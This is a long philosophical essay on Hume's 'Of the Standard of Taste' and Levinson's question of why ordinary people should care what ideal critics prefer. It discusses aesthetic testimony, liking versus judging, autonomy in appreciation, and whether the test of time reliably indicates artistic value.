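# Why anyone should defer to ideal critics' preferences in matters of taste

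## Hume's standard of taste and the question Levinson raised

Many people believe that arguments about books, music and pictures have no right answer, yet they read reviews, ask better-informed friends what to listen to, and pay for courses in how to look at paintings, which would be odd if one opinion were as good as another. Philosophers call whatever could settle these arguments a "standard of taste". The best-known candidate is the joint verdict of well-qualified critics, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). In 2002 Jerrold Levinson, an American philosopher of art, asked why, even if such critics exist and we can identify them, a person who isn't one of them should want to prefer what they prefer.

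### How Hume arrived at his critics

Hume wrote the essay in a hurry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn two essays, on suicide and on the immortality of the soul, from a planned volume. His publisher told him the rest was too thin to bind and sell, so he wrote this one to fill it out. He made nearly two hundred corrections to it over the next twenty years, mostly to the punctuation, but did not change the argument.

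The argument begins from two thoughts that most people hold but that conflict. The first is that feelings, which Hume calls sentiments, cannot be mistaken. A judgement about a matter of fact refers to something outside itself, so if a thousand people each hold a different opinion about the height of a mountain, at most one of them is right. A sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself. If a thousand people each respond differently to the same painting, each feeling is real and none is mistaken, because the beauty of things, on this view, "exists merely in the mind which contemplates them". It seems to follow that each of us should be content with our own response and leave other people's alone.

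The other thought is that some rankings are absurd. John Ogilby was a seventeenth-century translator of Virgil and Homer. Hume says that anyone who put him level with Milton would seem as extravagant as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. People happily grant that all tastes are equal when two works are close in quality, and forget the principle completely when the works are far apart. (Hume's second pair has aged less well. He thought it just as absurd to put Bunyan level with Addison, and plenty of readers today would put Bunyan first.)

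Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, a paper on the logic of Hume's essay, describes Hume's aim as showing that someone can locate beauty in human feeling without concluding that all taste is equally good. Hume compares beauty to colour. Many philosophers of his time held that colours exist only in the perceiver, yet everyone treats the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight as an object's true colour. Nobody relies on a man with jaundice to judge colours or a man with a fever to judge flavours. Similarly, if human minds are built much alike, certain features of a poem will tend to please them, and a person who gets no pleasure from those features may be in poor condition to receive it. Hume even calls the resulting sentiment "erroneous", but on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading this doesn't make it false, because sentiments can be better or worse but have no truth-value.

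Hume names five traits of a person in good condition, and he calls someone who has all five a "true judge". More recent philosophers say "ideal critic", a phrase Hume never used.

- Delicacy is the capacity to notice small ingredients in a mixture and respond to them, as a good palate picks out a faint taste of iron in a wine.
- Practice is long experience of an art, and more than one encounter with the work in question. A person who has read a poem once, in a hurry, can say little more than that it pleased him.
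- Comparison is acquaintance with works of different kinds and degrees of merit. Even the crudest ballad has some harmony, and a listener who has never heard anything better may well admire it.
- Freedom from prejudice is the ability to take up the position that a work requires. A critic who reads a speech written for another nation has to imagine himself in its audience, and a critic who is the author's friend has to forget it.
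- Good sense is the reasoning that taste relies on, for example in seeing whether the parts of a tragedy hang together and whether its characters think and act as people in their situation would.

These five items differ in kind. Windsor, following an earlier commentator, points out that practice and comparison are procedures for improving taste rather than characteristics of a person, and that good sense and freedom from prejudice are intellectual virtues that taste often needs but that are not part of it. Only delicacy belongs to taste proper. If that is right, much of what separates a critic from an ordinary reader is training that the reader could also undertake, with time and effort, though this leaves open whether she has any reason to do so.

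Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza try a hogshead of wine that has a fine reputation. Both pronounce it good, except that one detects a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The company laughs at them until somebody empties the hogshead and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied it, though this would have been harder to prove. Windsor points out that the key proves the two men tasted leather and iron, but not that leather and iron make a wine worse. Hume thinks the general rules of art, drawn from works that have pleased people in many ages and countries, can do for a poem what the key did for the wine and show that a blemish really is one.

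Hume says that the joint verdict of such critics, not that of any single critic, however delicate, is "the true standard of taste and beauty". He has good reason to ask for a joint verdict, since he allows that differences of temperament and age lead people to different favourites without any fault on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the standard to be the consensus of qualified judges over time and from several cultures, though it notes that a minority of commentators think Hume's real standard is the rules of art rather than the critics.

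### Whether there are such critics, and how anyone could find them

Two doubts about this proposal have taken up most of the literature, and both are separate from Levinson's.

One question is whether true judges exist. Hume says that they are rare even in the most cultivated ages. Commentators disagree about whether he meant real people, who have blind spots and sometimes differ, or perfect evaluators who never disagree. If he meant perfect evaluators, no actual reviewer has ever been a true judge. Hume replies that whether a given person has good sense, a delicate imagination and an unprejudiced mind is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they argue about other facts. For his purpose, it is enough that not all tastes are equally good.

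The other doubt is whether anyone could identify the true judges without circular reasoning. In the 1967 version by Peter Kivy, a philosopher of art, which Windsor quotes, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. This doesn't help someone who knows neither which works are good nor which critics are. Jeffrey Wieand, another commentator on Hume, answered that the circularity would only prevent us from finding the critics, who might still exist. Windsor thinks this concedes too much, because nobody has grounds to believe in a standard that nobody can locate.

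His own solution relies on the test of time, meaning a work's continued power to please across periods, cultures and changes of fashion. The works that pass it provide a sample of good art that no panel of critics had to select. We can then use general rules drawn from that sample to identify who notices things that others miss. Windsor imagines two friends arguing in the National Gallery over which of two Caravaggios is better. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large, and the other, who accepts the rule about proportion, has to admit that she hadn't seen it. After a few more episodes like that, she has evidence about whose eye is finer. Although the rule gives only a defeasible reason (an oversized hand is no blemish in a cubist painting), it still provides evidence.

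In *Reading Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, a master's thesis at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, Kwok (2014) breaks the circle at a different point, arguing that Hume never defines good art by reference to critics. On this reading, beauty is whatever forms or qualities please people because of the original constitution of the human mind, and critics are the people whose taste we can trust to detect it. That seems a fair reading of the colour analogy, but Kwok concedes that nobody has direct access to these original principles of the mind, so it helps more with defining beauty than with identifying it.

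The search may be hard even when the critic is an improved version of oneself. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that a person is unlikely to learn reliably how his own idealised self would respond to a given work, because life history and character so deeply shape how anyone appreciates art.

None of this is settled, but Levinson's question remains even if Hume is right about all of it. If true judges exist, agree with one another, and are known by name, an ordinary reader can still wonder what their preferences have to do with her.

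### The real problem

Levinson put the question in "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem", published in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism* in 2002 and reprinted in his collection *Contemplating Art* (2006). In the passages that Kwok quotes, Levinson calls the question practical rather than one about how to interpret Hume. He asks "why one should care what is truly beautiful", if the way to identify it is through the converging verdicts of ideal critics. He expects this question to occur to "an ordinary, skeptical art-lover" who has just heard Hume's solution.

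We can call one such person Joan. She reads thrillers on the train, plays pop songs while she cooks, and is content with both. A friend tells her that ideal critics prefer Proust and Schubert. Joan accepts this, and she also accepts that the critics notice things she misses, have read and heard far more than she has, and agree with one another. She has tried a volume of Proust and found it slow. She has learned only how certain other people respond to certain works, and she still enjoys her thrillers as much as she did before.

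Hume's starting point makes Joan's position stronger than it would be on other subjects. If a doctor tells her that a mole on her arm needs treatment, she has an obvious reason to listen, because she wants to be healthy and the doctor is more likely than she is to be right about the mole. But on Hume's account, her enjoyment of the thriller can't be false, because it isn't a claim about the world. The colour analogy doesn't give her much reason to defer either. People need to agree about colours to match paint and read traffic lights, whereas very little goes wrong in Joan's life if she and the critics enjoy different books. Similarly, the key in the hogshead showed that the bystanders were wrong to laugh, but they had still enjoyed the wine.

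Hume offers Joan a little help. He writes that everyone agrees in valuing the character of a true judge, and that a delicate taste is always desirable because it is the source of "the finest and most innocent enjoyments" open to human beings. Joan can value the character of a true judge without wanting to become one, just as people admire perfect pitch without wanting to acquire it. The remark about enjoyment is more promising, but it concerns the pleasures of people who already have a delicate taste, and Joan doesn't have one.

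Kwok thinks the question should not trouble Hume. Criticism as Hume describes it aims to judge beauty correctly, whereas Levinson's sceptic wants enjoyment. These aims differ because a true judge may well enjoy a lesser work more than a greater one if the lesser work's intended audience is closer to her in outlook. Kwok therefore argues that people who care about true beauty will not ask why they should, and that for those who only want enjoyment, the question has no interesting general answer because it depends on each person's education, leisure and temperament.

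The historical half of this is probably right, and Levinson could grant it without loss, since he says the paper is not primarily a work of historical scholarship. The dilemma is less convincing, because Joan may belong to neither group. She may care about beauty somewhat, suspect that she could care about it more, and want to know whether that would be worth the trouble. And although what it takes to learn to enjoy Proust varies from person to person, we can still ask in general what there is to gain from it. Wieand also replied to Levinson, in *Hume's Real Problem* (2003), and Levinson defended his question in the same issue of the journal.

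The answer to Levinson's question depends a good deal on how critics are related to artistic value. On a tracking view, critics detect a value that does not depend on their verdict, roughly as a thermometer detects heat. On a constitutive view, a work is good because ideal critics would favour it. If the constitutive view is correct, telling Joan that Proust is better is just telling her that people of a certain description would favour him, and in asking why she should care, she is questioning the standard itself. If the tracking view is correct, the critics' preferences are only evidence of a work's value, and she can ask what that value is and what good it would do her. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, reports that Levinson prefers the tracking view. It looks like the better starting point, because it allows an answer that appeals to something other than the critics'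 approval.

Riggle also notes that Hume never presented the true judge as a model for everyone's life. Hume wanted a way to settle disputes about works, and for that it is enough that some people are better placed to judge than others. Levinson extended the view into an ideal for living, in which people who seek aesthetic value ought to develop their own sensibilities until they respond as the critics do. Joan could accept everything Hume says about Milton and Ogilby but reject Levinson's ideal. She would then believe that Proust is the better writer and still choose to read her thriller.

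## Four things that deferring to a critic can mean

Joan could defer to the critics about Proust in four ways. She could believe that *Swann's Way*, the first volume of his long novel, is a great book because they say so. She could choose to read it because they recommend it. She could like it, as they do. Or she could train herself to like it through practice, comparison with other books and perhaps some teaching. We can call this cultivation. People use the word "defer" for all four, and it is easy to argue for one of them and think you have argued for another.

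In practice, people often do one of these without the others. Joan already believes that *Swann's Way* is great, on the critics' word, and has no plans to pick it up again. Her brother distrusts critics and reads the book on a long flight to test their praise, which has therefore affected what he reads but not what he believes. A schoolgirl whose teacher makes her read it may enjoy it without having chosen it or having any opinion on whether it is good. A student who would like to enjoy Proust one day might start with shorter French novels, without yet reading *Swann's Way* or deciding whether it deserves its reputation.

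A reason to defer in one of these ways may also not be a reason to defer in another. The agreement of many good critics is a reason to believe that the book is great, but Joan may have only one week's holiday and strongly want to spend it on something quick. A book club that meets on Thursday gives her a reason to read the novel but not to think well of it. If a rich uncle offers her a thousand pounds to enjoy it, she has a reason to sign up for a course on Proust, but the money doesn't make the book any more likeable. Even if she were sure that the novel deserved to be liked, she could sensibly decide that learning to like it wasn't worth months of practice.

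### Believing on a critic's word

Most of what we know comes from other people, and we can reasonably accept a fact like the height of Everest without checking it ourselves. But philosophers have long suspected that beauty is different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), Kant wrote in 1790 that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it will not force him to agree in his heart. Richard Wollheim, a twentieth-century philosopher of art, stated the idea as the "acquaintance principle", on which judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and one person can pass them to another only within very narrow limits. Taken strictly, the principle is too strong, since we can surely learn something about a painting from a good photograph of it.

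The dispute concerns pure testimony, in which a critic says a book is excellent and gives no reasons. Pessimists hold that the hearer cannot legitimately conclude from this alone that the book is excellent. Optimists hold that she can, if she takes ordinary care about whom she trusts.

Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, distinguished two kinds of pessimism. On an "unavailability" view, the critic's word gives the hearer no knowledge. On an "unusability" view, it can, but some further norm forbids her from basing her belief on it.

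He finds unavailability hard to defend. Some might hold it because they think there is no aesthetic knowledge, but then pessimists shouldn't tell Joan to judge for herself, since she wouldn't gain any knowledge that way either. Others might hold it because critics disagree so much that nobody can tell which ones are reliable. But that much disagreement should make Joan doubt her own judgement too, and she would end up with no opinions about novels at all.

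There is also a positive argument that critics can pass on knowledge. Suppose Joan has checked a friend's verdicts on thirty novels by reading the books, and found the friend right each time. If the friend's next verdict is true and not wildly improbable, Joan has the same kind of evidence for it as she has that the corner shop will be open tomorrow. A pessimist who still feels that Joan shouldn't simply believe her friend has to say that the knowledge is available to her but that she may not use it.

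That sounds odd, and Hopkins defends it with the example of specialists. A historian may think a colleague at least as good a judge as she is, and accept that the colleague knows the answer to some disputed question, but not adopt that answer until she has worked through the evidence, because settling such questions for herself is part of her job. The norm only stops her from believing something on evidence that would satisfy anyone outside the field, and never makes her believe anything without evidence.

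For art, Hopkins considers two norms of this kind. One is the acquaintance principle, which he reinterprets as a rule about using knowledge rather than a condition for having it. The other, which he calls the Requirement, is that a person must grasp what makes the work good. The two would differ if there were laws of taste, for example that every poem with a certain metre is graceful. Someone who understood why the law held could satisfy the Requirement by applying it to a poem she hadn't read, but under the acquaintance principle she would still have to read it. Hopkins commits to neither norm and leaves open where such a norm would get its authority.

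The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies from optimists, in an entry that Jon Robson, a leading optimist, co-wrote. Many epistemologists think that only truth and evidence can bear on whether to believe something, so a norm like Hopkins's could not apply to beliefs. Aaron Meskin grants that people's word about art is usually less trustworthy than their word about other things, but he attributes this to snobbery and lack of education, which would make it a difference of degree. Optimists also point to cases where few people feel uneasy, such as believing on others' word that a distant valley is beautiful or that a lost play was good.

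Pessimists get some of their best evidence from conversation. It sounds wrong to say that *Guernica* is harrowing if you have never seen it. Robson's explanation is that the remark misleadingly suggests the speaker has seen the painting, so her mistake is in saying it rather than in believing it. This is plausible but incomplete. Speakers can usually cancel such a suggestion by denying it, yet adding "but I haven't seen it" makes this remark sound stranger.

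Fileva (2023) concludes in *My Delicate Taste* that no argument for pessimism defeats a plausible version of optimism, though optimists still have to explain why pessimism is so appealing. That seems about right, because the inductive argument is hard to resist and a norm with no known source is a weak reason to tell Joan to ignore a friend with a perfect record.

But Levinson's question still needs an answer, whichever side is right. Even a strict pessimist accepts that Joan can learn from others what the critics prefer, since that is a fact about the critics. And even a confident optimist agrees that being told about a novel doesn't give her the experience of reading it.

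### Acting on a recommendation

Choosing a book on a critic's word is much less controversial, so much so that it seems to refute pessimism. As Hopkins himself puts the objection, there is nothing wrong with going to a film because a friend recommends it. This would be wrong if it were irrational, and it is rational only if the friend's word gives one a warranted belief that the film is more worth seeing than most others. So the friend's word must give such beliefs, and people must be allowed to hold them.

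He replies that the norm lapses when nobody could comply with it. Someone who wants to see a film tonight can't first see everything that is showing. If she stays neutral about all the films, she has to pick one at random or stay at home. So she may use what her friend knows until she has seen the film, when the norm applies again.

Hopkins tests this on a film that leaves the viewer undecided. If optimists are right, it is hard to see why the friend's opinion shouldn't settle the matter, but Hopkins is strongly inclined to say it should count for nothing. He admits he can't argue a determined optimist out of the opposite view. Ordinary practice gives him only mixed support, because people who come out of a film with mixed feelings do ask others what they thought, and not always just to make conversation.

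A simpler explanation may be open to both sides. To pick a novel for the train, Joan only needs to think it a better bet than the others on the stall, not to believe that it is excellent. Meskin similarly holds that we learn from a recommendation how likely we are to judge the work good ourselves. Keren Gorodeisky, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, objects that people sometimes spend a great deal of time and money to see a work that others have praised, which is hard to make sense of unless they are close to knowing that it is good. That may be so, but a large enough possible reward can justify an expensive trip even when the chance that the work is good is fairly modest.

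Either way, a critic's recommendation gives Joan some reason to try a work, and trying it may take only an evening. But this reason weakens quickly once she has some evidence of her own. She has now tried one volume of Proust, so the praise that got her to open it is much weaker evidence about whether she would enjoy the rest.

### Why nobody can like a book on request

Joan can't enjoy *Swann's Way* just by deciding to. To get her uncle's thousand pounds, she could read every page and tell him that she loved it, but neither would make her enjoy it. Belief isn't voluntary either, but unlike liking, it responds directly to testimony. When Joan learns that the critics admire Proust, she thinks more highly of him but doesn't enjoy reading him any more than before.

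Kant and Hume both noticed this but drew different lessons from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) quotes a passage in which Kant imagines that someone takes him to a play he dislikes and then cites famous critics to prove that it is beautiful. Kant says he would stop his ears. Hume was more hopeful. He accepted that some beauties, especially natural ones, either please us at first sight or can't be argued into pleasing us. But he thought that in the fine arts we often need a good deal of reasoning "in order to feel the proper sentiment". The reasoning shows us what is in the work, and the feeling may follow.

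In 1949 the American philosopher Arnold Isenberg gave a good account of how a critic helps with this. A critic who praises a painting might mention the wavelike contour formed by the figures in the foreground. Isenberg thought the critic was giving directions for looking, so that the viewer comes to see what the critic saw. The remark can't prove that the painting is good, because nobody believes that every painting with such a contour is better for having it. A critic could give Joan similar directions, such as to read the long sentences aloud or to watch for a remark that returns two hundred pages later, though she might still not enjoy the book.

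Even if she could like a work simply because the critics do, as a snob perhaps can, she would not thereby like what they like. Khor (2025) explains in *Aesthetic Hedonism and the Problem with Aesthetic Akrasia* that philosophers who tie aesthetic value to pleasure count a pleasure as aesthetic only if it comes from the work's own qualities. Someone who enjoys a film because a critic acclaimed it is enjoying the acclaim rather than the film's own qualities.

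Since nobody can adjust liking at will, it often fails to match a person's judgement. This happens to professionals as well. Roger Ebert, the American film critic, wrote of *The Mummy* (1999) that he couldn't defend the script, the direction or the acting, and that nearly every minute had cheered him up. Khor, then an undergraduate, uses the term "aesthetic akrasia" for cases where someone's judgement of a work and liking for it don't fit together. ("Akrasia" is the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement.)

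A guilty pleasure is the familiar case of enjoying a work more than you think it deserves. A viewer might think the sitcom *How I Met Your Mother* is mediocre and know of better things to watch, but enjoy it anyway. People can also enjoy a work less than they think it deserves. For example, a reader might admire *Pride and Prejudice* but be unable to warm to it because Elizabeth Bennet reminds her of her sister.

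Joan isn't quite an example, because on Khor's account people in this condition understand the merits that fail to move them, and Joan has only heard about Proust's. A better example would be a lifelong reader who is looking forward to a thriller even though she can explain in detail why Proust is a finer writer than its author.

That reader is not irrational in the way that weak-willed people are often said to be. The two cases look alike, but weakness of will involves a resolution. Someone who decides to watch only good films, starts one by Louis Malle, and switches back to *Family Guy* after ten minutes has failed to do what he intended. Someone who just likes *Family Guy*, and thinks it mediocre, never intended to like anything else. Khor takes this point from Martínez Marín, and it seems correct.

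It doesn't quite settle the matter, because an attitude can be irrational without any broken resolution. A person who is terrified of a spider he knows is harmless has broken no resolution, yet we still think his fear is irrational. But to fear the spider is to see it as dangerous, which he believes it isn't, whereas someone can enjoy a sitcom without seeing it as a masterpiece. There is no contradiction in thinking one work better and liking another more, just as there is none in preferring your own child while thinking your neighbour's cleverer. We could call this a fault only if we also claimed that good works merit liking in proportion to their quality. Using the word "guilty" seems to assume this claim, which needs a separate argument.

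Khor also thinks these cases count against aesthetic hedonism, the view that a work's aesthetic value consists in the pleasure it gives when properly understood. If that view were true, he argues, anyone who correctly judged a work to be good would have to like it. This doesn't follow, because hedonists place the value in a work's capacity to please. Someone can correctly judge that a work has that capacity without liking it, just as a doctor can correctly judge that a drug relieves headaches without getting any relief from it herself.

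### Judging for oneself

Suppose Joan deferred to the critics as much as she could, letting them tell her what to believe, what to read and what to look for in it. Nguyen (2020), in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, argues that she would lose most of what makes an interest in art worth having. His explanation also suggests where Hopkins's unexplained norm might come from.

He asks us to imagine Brandon, who goes round museums with an audio guide. Brandon looks at each painting the guide mentions, finds every detail it describes, and agrees with its verdict only once he can see the relevant qualities for himself. He never looks at anything else, and he conducts his whole aesthetic life this way. Brandon lacks autonomy, because he never decides what to look at or works out an interpretation. The acquaintance principle can't explain what is missing, since he has experienced everything he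 judges.

Nguyen contrasts Brandon with Kate, who thinks hard about every film she sees. She sometimes breaks the acquaintance principle by judging films she hasn't seen by the director's earlier work. Nguyen would correct some of her remarks and otherwise leave her alone, but he would urge Brandon to try doing without the guide.

We don't ask for this much independence elsewhere. In science and medicine, a person only needs good reasons for trusting her sources. Nguyen takes the pills his doctor prescribes, though he can't check the pharmacology. In art, he says, we expect people to grasp the reasons for the judgement itself. This is puzzling if the purpose of judging art is to get the right answer, because then we should defer to whoever is best at it.

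Nguyen's solution is that we aim at correct judgements but mainly value the activity of reaching them, as we do in many games. When he and his spouse play board games, both try to win, but neither reads strategy guides in private, because a player who got too far ahead would spoil the contest. They adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Similarly, a reader tries to get *Swann's Way* right because the attempt makes her notice things and revise her first impressions. If she only asks an expert for the verdict, she skips that activity, like someone who looks up the answers to a crossword. On Nguyen's account, a careful reading that ends in a negative verdict can also be worthwhile.

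The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a person who has accepted a critic's verdict can still read the book with full attention. If attention is what matters, then autonomy is only a means to it, and deference does no harm unless it ends the reading. Much of Nguyen's discussion fits this. He objects to settling an argument about the animated film *Paprika* by announcing that 83% of the critics on a review site liked it, but not to reading good critics and then watching the film again with their points in mind. But he also thinks that attention is better in kind when the reader directs it herself, which the reply doesn't address.

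In *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), Nguyen goes further and treats the ban on aesthetic testimony as a social norm. On his view, we could use critics' verdicts as we use doctors', but we have adopted rules against it to protect an activity we enjoy, much as players accept the rules of a game. That would explain where Hopkins's norm comes from. It would also make the norm weaker than many pessimists would like, since someone who doesn't care for the activity can ask why she should follow its rules.

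None of this counts against cultivating one's taste, and Nguyen describes how he cultivated his own. He used to live on TV dinners and fast food and liked anything crunchy and salty. Then he went on a trip with a friend who knew about food, and ate subtler, more complex things. Back in his small town, the burgers and fish sticks had lost their appeal, and he had to travel a long way for a satisfying meal. He thinks his aesthetic life had improved in important ways, even though he now approved of much less of what he ate. His tastes changed because he chose to take the trip and chose what to eat, without his ever deciding to like anything.

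### Where Levinson's question applies

Joan already accepts the belief that Levinson's sceptic is asked to accept, and she can't make herself like a work by deciding to. But she can decide whether to expose herself, as Nguyen did, to works that may change what she likes. So Levinson's question is mainly about cultivation, which can take years.

Cultivation also consists largely of choosing, again and again, to read things one doesn't yet enjoy. A recommendation can justify one evening with a new author, but Joan would need a better reason to give up a year of evenings when she is content with what she already reads. Nguyen's account gives her a reason to read attentively and make up her own mind, but she could do that with thrillers. An answer to Levinson has to show what she would gain by reading the critics' favourites instead.

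## Levinson's answer that critics point to richer experience

Levinson answers that ideal critics can lead Joan to experiences more worth having than those she gets now. If he is right, she has reason to listen to them, just as a walker has reason to listen to someone who knows where the good views are. But he has to show, without relying on the critics' own word, that they know which experiences are more worth having. To do so, he starts with works that have passed the test of time and uses them to identify the critics.

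### The argument in steps

Riggle and other commentators summarise the argument in slightly different ways. Their accounts together give something like this:

1. Some works have passed the test of time, and a few of them, the masterworks, have done so to an outstanding degree.
2. The best explanation is that masterworks have an unusual capacity to give people experiences worth having for their own sake.
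3. Ideal critics are the people who appreciate masterworks fully and for the right reasons.
4. So when ideal critics prefer one work to another, including among works that have not passed the test of time, their preference is good evidence that it has more of this capacity.
5. Everyone has a reason to want experiences that are more worth having.
6. So everyone has a reason to care what ideal critics prefer.

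Levinson takes the second step cautiously. In a passage that Robson quotes in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, he says that masterpieces "singularly stand the test of time" and infers only that it is "a reasonable supposition" that they have high artistic value.

The order of the steps is meant to avoid the circle that Kivy found in Hume. As Zahrádka (2014) explains in *Does "Great" Art Exist?*, Levinson treats the test of time as a sign of value that doesn't depend on what ideal critics think. Suppose Joan wonders whether to trust her newspaper's novel reviewer. She can first check whether the reviewer responds fully to works whose standing is settled, such as *Hamlet*, and can explain what is good about them. If so, she can take the reviewer's opinion of this year's novels more seriously.

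Joan can't skip the critics and compare the new novels with *Hamlet* herself. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), which builds on Levinson's argument, points out that what makes one work excellent may not be a principle for judging another that works in a different way. *Hamlet* has a ghost, for example, but a comic novel is no worse for lacking one. So Levinson uses the masterworks to identify critics, whereas Windsor used them mainly as a source of general rules.

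### What long survival shows

Hume's example of the test of time is Homer, who pleased people in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Hume accepts that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while. But later generations and foreigners don't share the prejudice, so the poet's reputation doesn't last.

This is a good reason to trust old reputations more than new ones. Frank Sibley, a twentieth-century philosopher of art, said that nobody could sensibly attribute the long agreement about *Oedipus* to personal bias or a passing fad. Robson adds that nobody alive is a friend or rival of Sophocles, and that whatever novelty his plays once had wore off long ago. Robson also cites experiments in which trivial things affect people's judgements. Right-handed people tend to prefer paintings with the main interest on the right. Ginsburgh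 and van Ours found that the order in which musicians played at the Queen Elisabeth competition affected how well they did, although the organisers assigned the order at random and the judges were experts. Such things can easily affect a verdict reached in one evening, but it is hard to believe that they explain a verdict shared by critics over many centuries.

Joan wasn't in ancient Athens, so she can only learn about Homer's record from other people. Robson argues that anyone who accepts the test of time therefore has to give up pessimism about aesthetic testimony. Levinson seems happy to do so. He cites a judgement about the slow movement of Beethoven's Third Symphony, made "on the basis of centuries of testimony", as a clear case of a legitimate second-hand judgement. A strict pessimist has to stop at the second step, but Joan can continue because she already believes on other people's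 word that Proust and Schubert are great.

Saying what has to survive is harder. Anthony Savile, who has given the fullest modern account of the test of time, thinks that a work passes if it holds our attention for long enough, under an appropriate interpretation and for its own sake. Robson's counterexample is William McGonagall, a Victorian poet whose lines on the Tay Bridge disaster are still in print more than a century after his death. People read his verse closely and for its own sake because it is spectacularly bad. Robson concludes that a work passes only if the judgement that it is excellent lasts.

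That seems right, but it raises the question of whose judgement counts. Robson says "suitable" critics' and deliberately leaves open who they are. If they have to be ideal critics, the circularity returns, because Joan would need to find them before she could find the masterworks. We can probably avoid this by counting ordinary audiences as well. People who laugh at McGonagall don't think he is a great poet, and they don't need special qualifications to tell us so.

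Even so, a work can please many kinds of people for a long time without giving any of them very much. Nursery rhymes have pleased children for centuries, perhaps because they are so easy to enjoy. Levinson needs the masterworks to give experiences that are especially worth having, and their lasting appeal doesn't establish that they do. People have also kept calling Homer great, which they don't say of "Humpty Dumpty", and this helps his case. But people can learn from their teachers to call something great, and this objection applies less to the record of enjoyment.

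### Whether power explains which works survive

The objection is that schools, publishers and museums keep some works famous for reasons that have little to do with the experiences they give. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that people's taste in art follows their class and education, and that liking difficult work helps set people apart. If that mostly explains why people admire certain works, then when Joan's friend recommends Schubert, he is mainly telling her what educated people like to be seen enjoying.

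Barbara Herrnstein Smith, an American literary theorist, made a similar point about which texts survive in *Contingencies of Value* (1988). Zahrádka quotes her argument that people with cultural power tend to belong to the established classes or to serve them, so the texts that survive will tend to be ones that "appear to reflect and reinforce establishment ideologies".

Willie van Peer tested this idea in 1996 by comparing *Romeo and Juliet* with its main source, Arthur Brooke's poem *The Tragicall History of Romeus and Juliet* (1562). The two works tell much the same story, but Brooke moralises and urges readers to obey the social order, whereas Shakespeare makes love more important than social rules. If survival depended on supporting the establishment, Brooke's poem should have done better than Shakespeare's play, but hardly anyone reads it. Zahrádka adds that many famous works attacked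 the conventions of their day, including Manet's *Olympia* and Nabokov's *Lolita*.

One pair of works can't settle how much ideology matters, especially when one of the authors is Shakespeare. But it shows that conformity isn't enough for a work to last, and Robson makes the same point more generally. Most works by privileged people who wanted to flatter the establishment have disappeared, like most other works. Privilege may have helped a work get noticed, but something else must have determined which of these works lasted. Quality is an obvious explanation, though luck is another.

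Zahrádka goes further and claims that aesthetic reasons are the only systematic explanation of why most forgotten works failed. He says the literary tradition contains few women because, with few exceptions, women had no access to literary education before 1800 and couldn't publish in the established genres, not because anyone kept their books out of the canon. This explains why many books were never written, but it can't explain every case of neglect. He himself mentions the Czech artist Běla Kolářová, whose work the Museum of Modern Art in New York had only recently bought. Robson's position is easier to defend. He draws no conclusion from a work's failure to pass the test, since prejudice may have caused its neglect or the only copy may have burned. Levinson can accept this too, because he only needs the surviving works to be good.

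Smith has a second argument that doesn't depend on class. She says that nearly every one of Shakespeare's sonnets has at some time given her as intense a literary experience as she can have, and at some other time struck her as clumsy or silly. She thinks that our judgement of a work always depends on our needs, interests and past experience, which change. On this view, a work's long success shows only that it has kept meeting the needs of a certain group, such as critics.

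Levinson could accept most of what she reports. A sonnet that moves her one year and bores her the next still has the capacity to move her, and few thrillers could give nearly every reader like Smith the most intense experience that reader is capable of. But she is right to ask who the masterworks have pleased. If their admirers in every century had much the same schooling, the second step of the argument shows only that these works reward people with that schooling. Some long-standing reputations also collapse. A review of *Reading David Hume’s “Of the Standard of Taste”*, a collection edited by Babette Babich, notes that works that had withstood the test of time can shift in value in another era.

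Zahrádka argues that the point about schooling leads to an infinite regress. He says a work becomes canonical only because critics recommend it. Those critics have authority because they recognised earlier canonical works, and those works owed their position to still earlier critics, so nothing in the chain justifies the first verdict.

The regress depends on the claim that only critics can make a work canonical, which looks false for many of the best examples. Shakespeare's plays had to please people who paid a penny to stand in the theatre yard and didn't need critics to tell them what to enjoy. The claim is closer to the truth for the plays' later history, since most people now first encounter them at school. A careful version of Levinson's argument should therefore rely most on works that keep pleasing people who haven't been told to admire them, though there are probably fewer of these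 than there are books on university reading lists.

### Two experiments on repeated exposure

A canonical painting appears on postcards, on posters and in textbooks. If people come to like whatever they see often, the painting might stay famous just because it is already famous, whatever its quality.

The psychologist James Cutting found some evidence for this. In experiments published in 2003 and described by Robson, he showed his students some Impressionist paintings more often than others. The more often they had seen a painting, the more they liked it, often without being aware that they had seen it before. Other researchers have since found the same "mere exposure effect" in several other arts. Cutting concluded that museums, authors and publishers teach the public to like certain images by constantly showing them, and that mere exposure is "a prime vehicle for canon maintenance".

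The experiments suggest how a painting that is already famous might maintain its popularity, but not how it became famous. Robson points out that galleries usually choose what to hang and what to print on postcards because they think it is good. If so, how often we see a painting is a rough sign of its quality, and liking familiar paintings more is a crude but reasonable habit. This reply assumes that the curators' taste isn't just a result of what they saw most often as students.

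In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan, Moore and Kieran tested whether repeated exposure increases people's liking for bad art as much as for good art. They used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American artist whose prints of glowing cottages sold in enormous numbers but whom critics mostly despise. Repeated exposure lowered people's liking for his paintings. They concluded from this that mere exposure can't fully explain how canons form.

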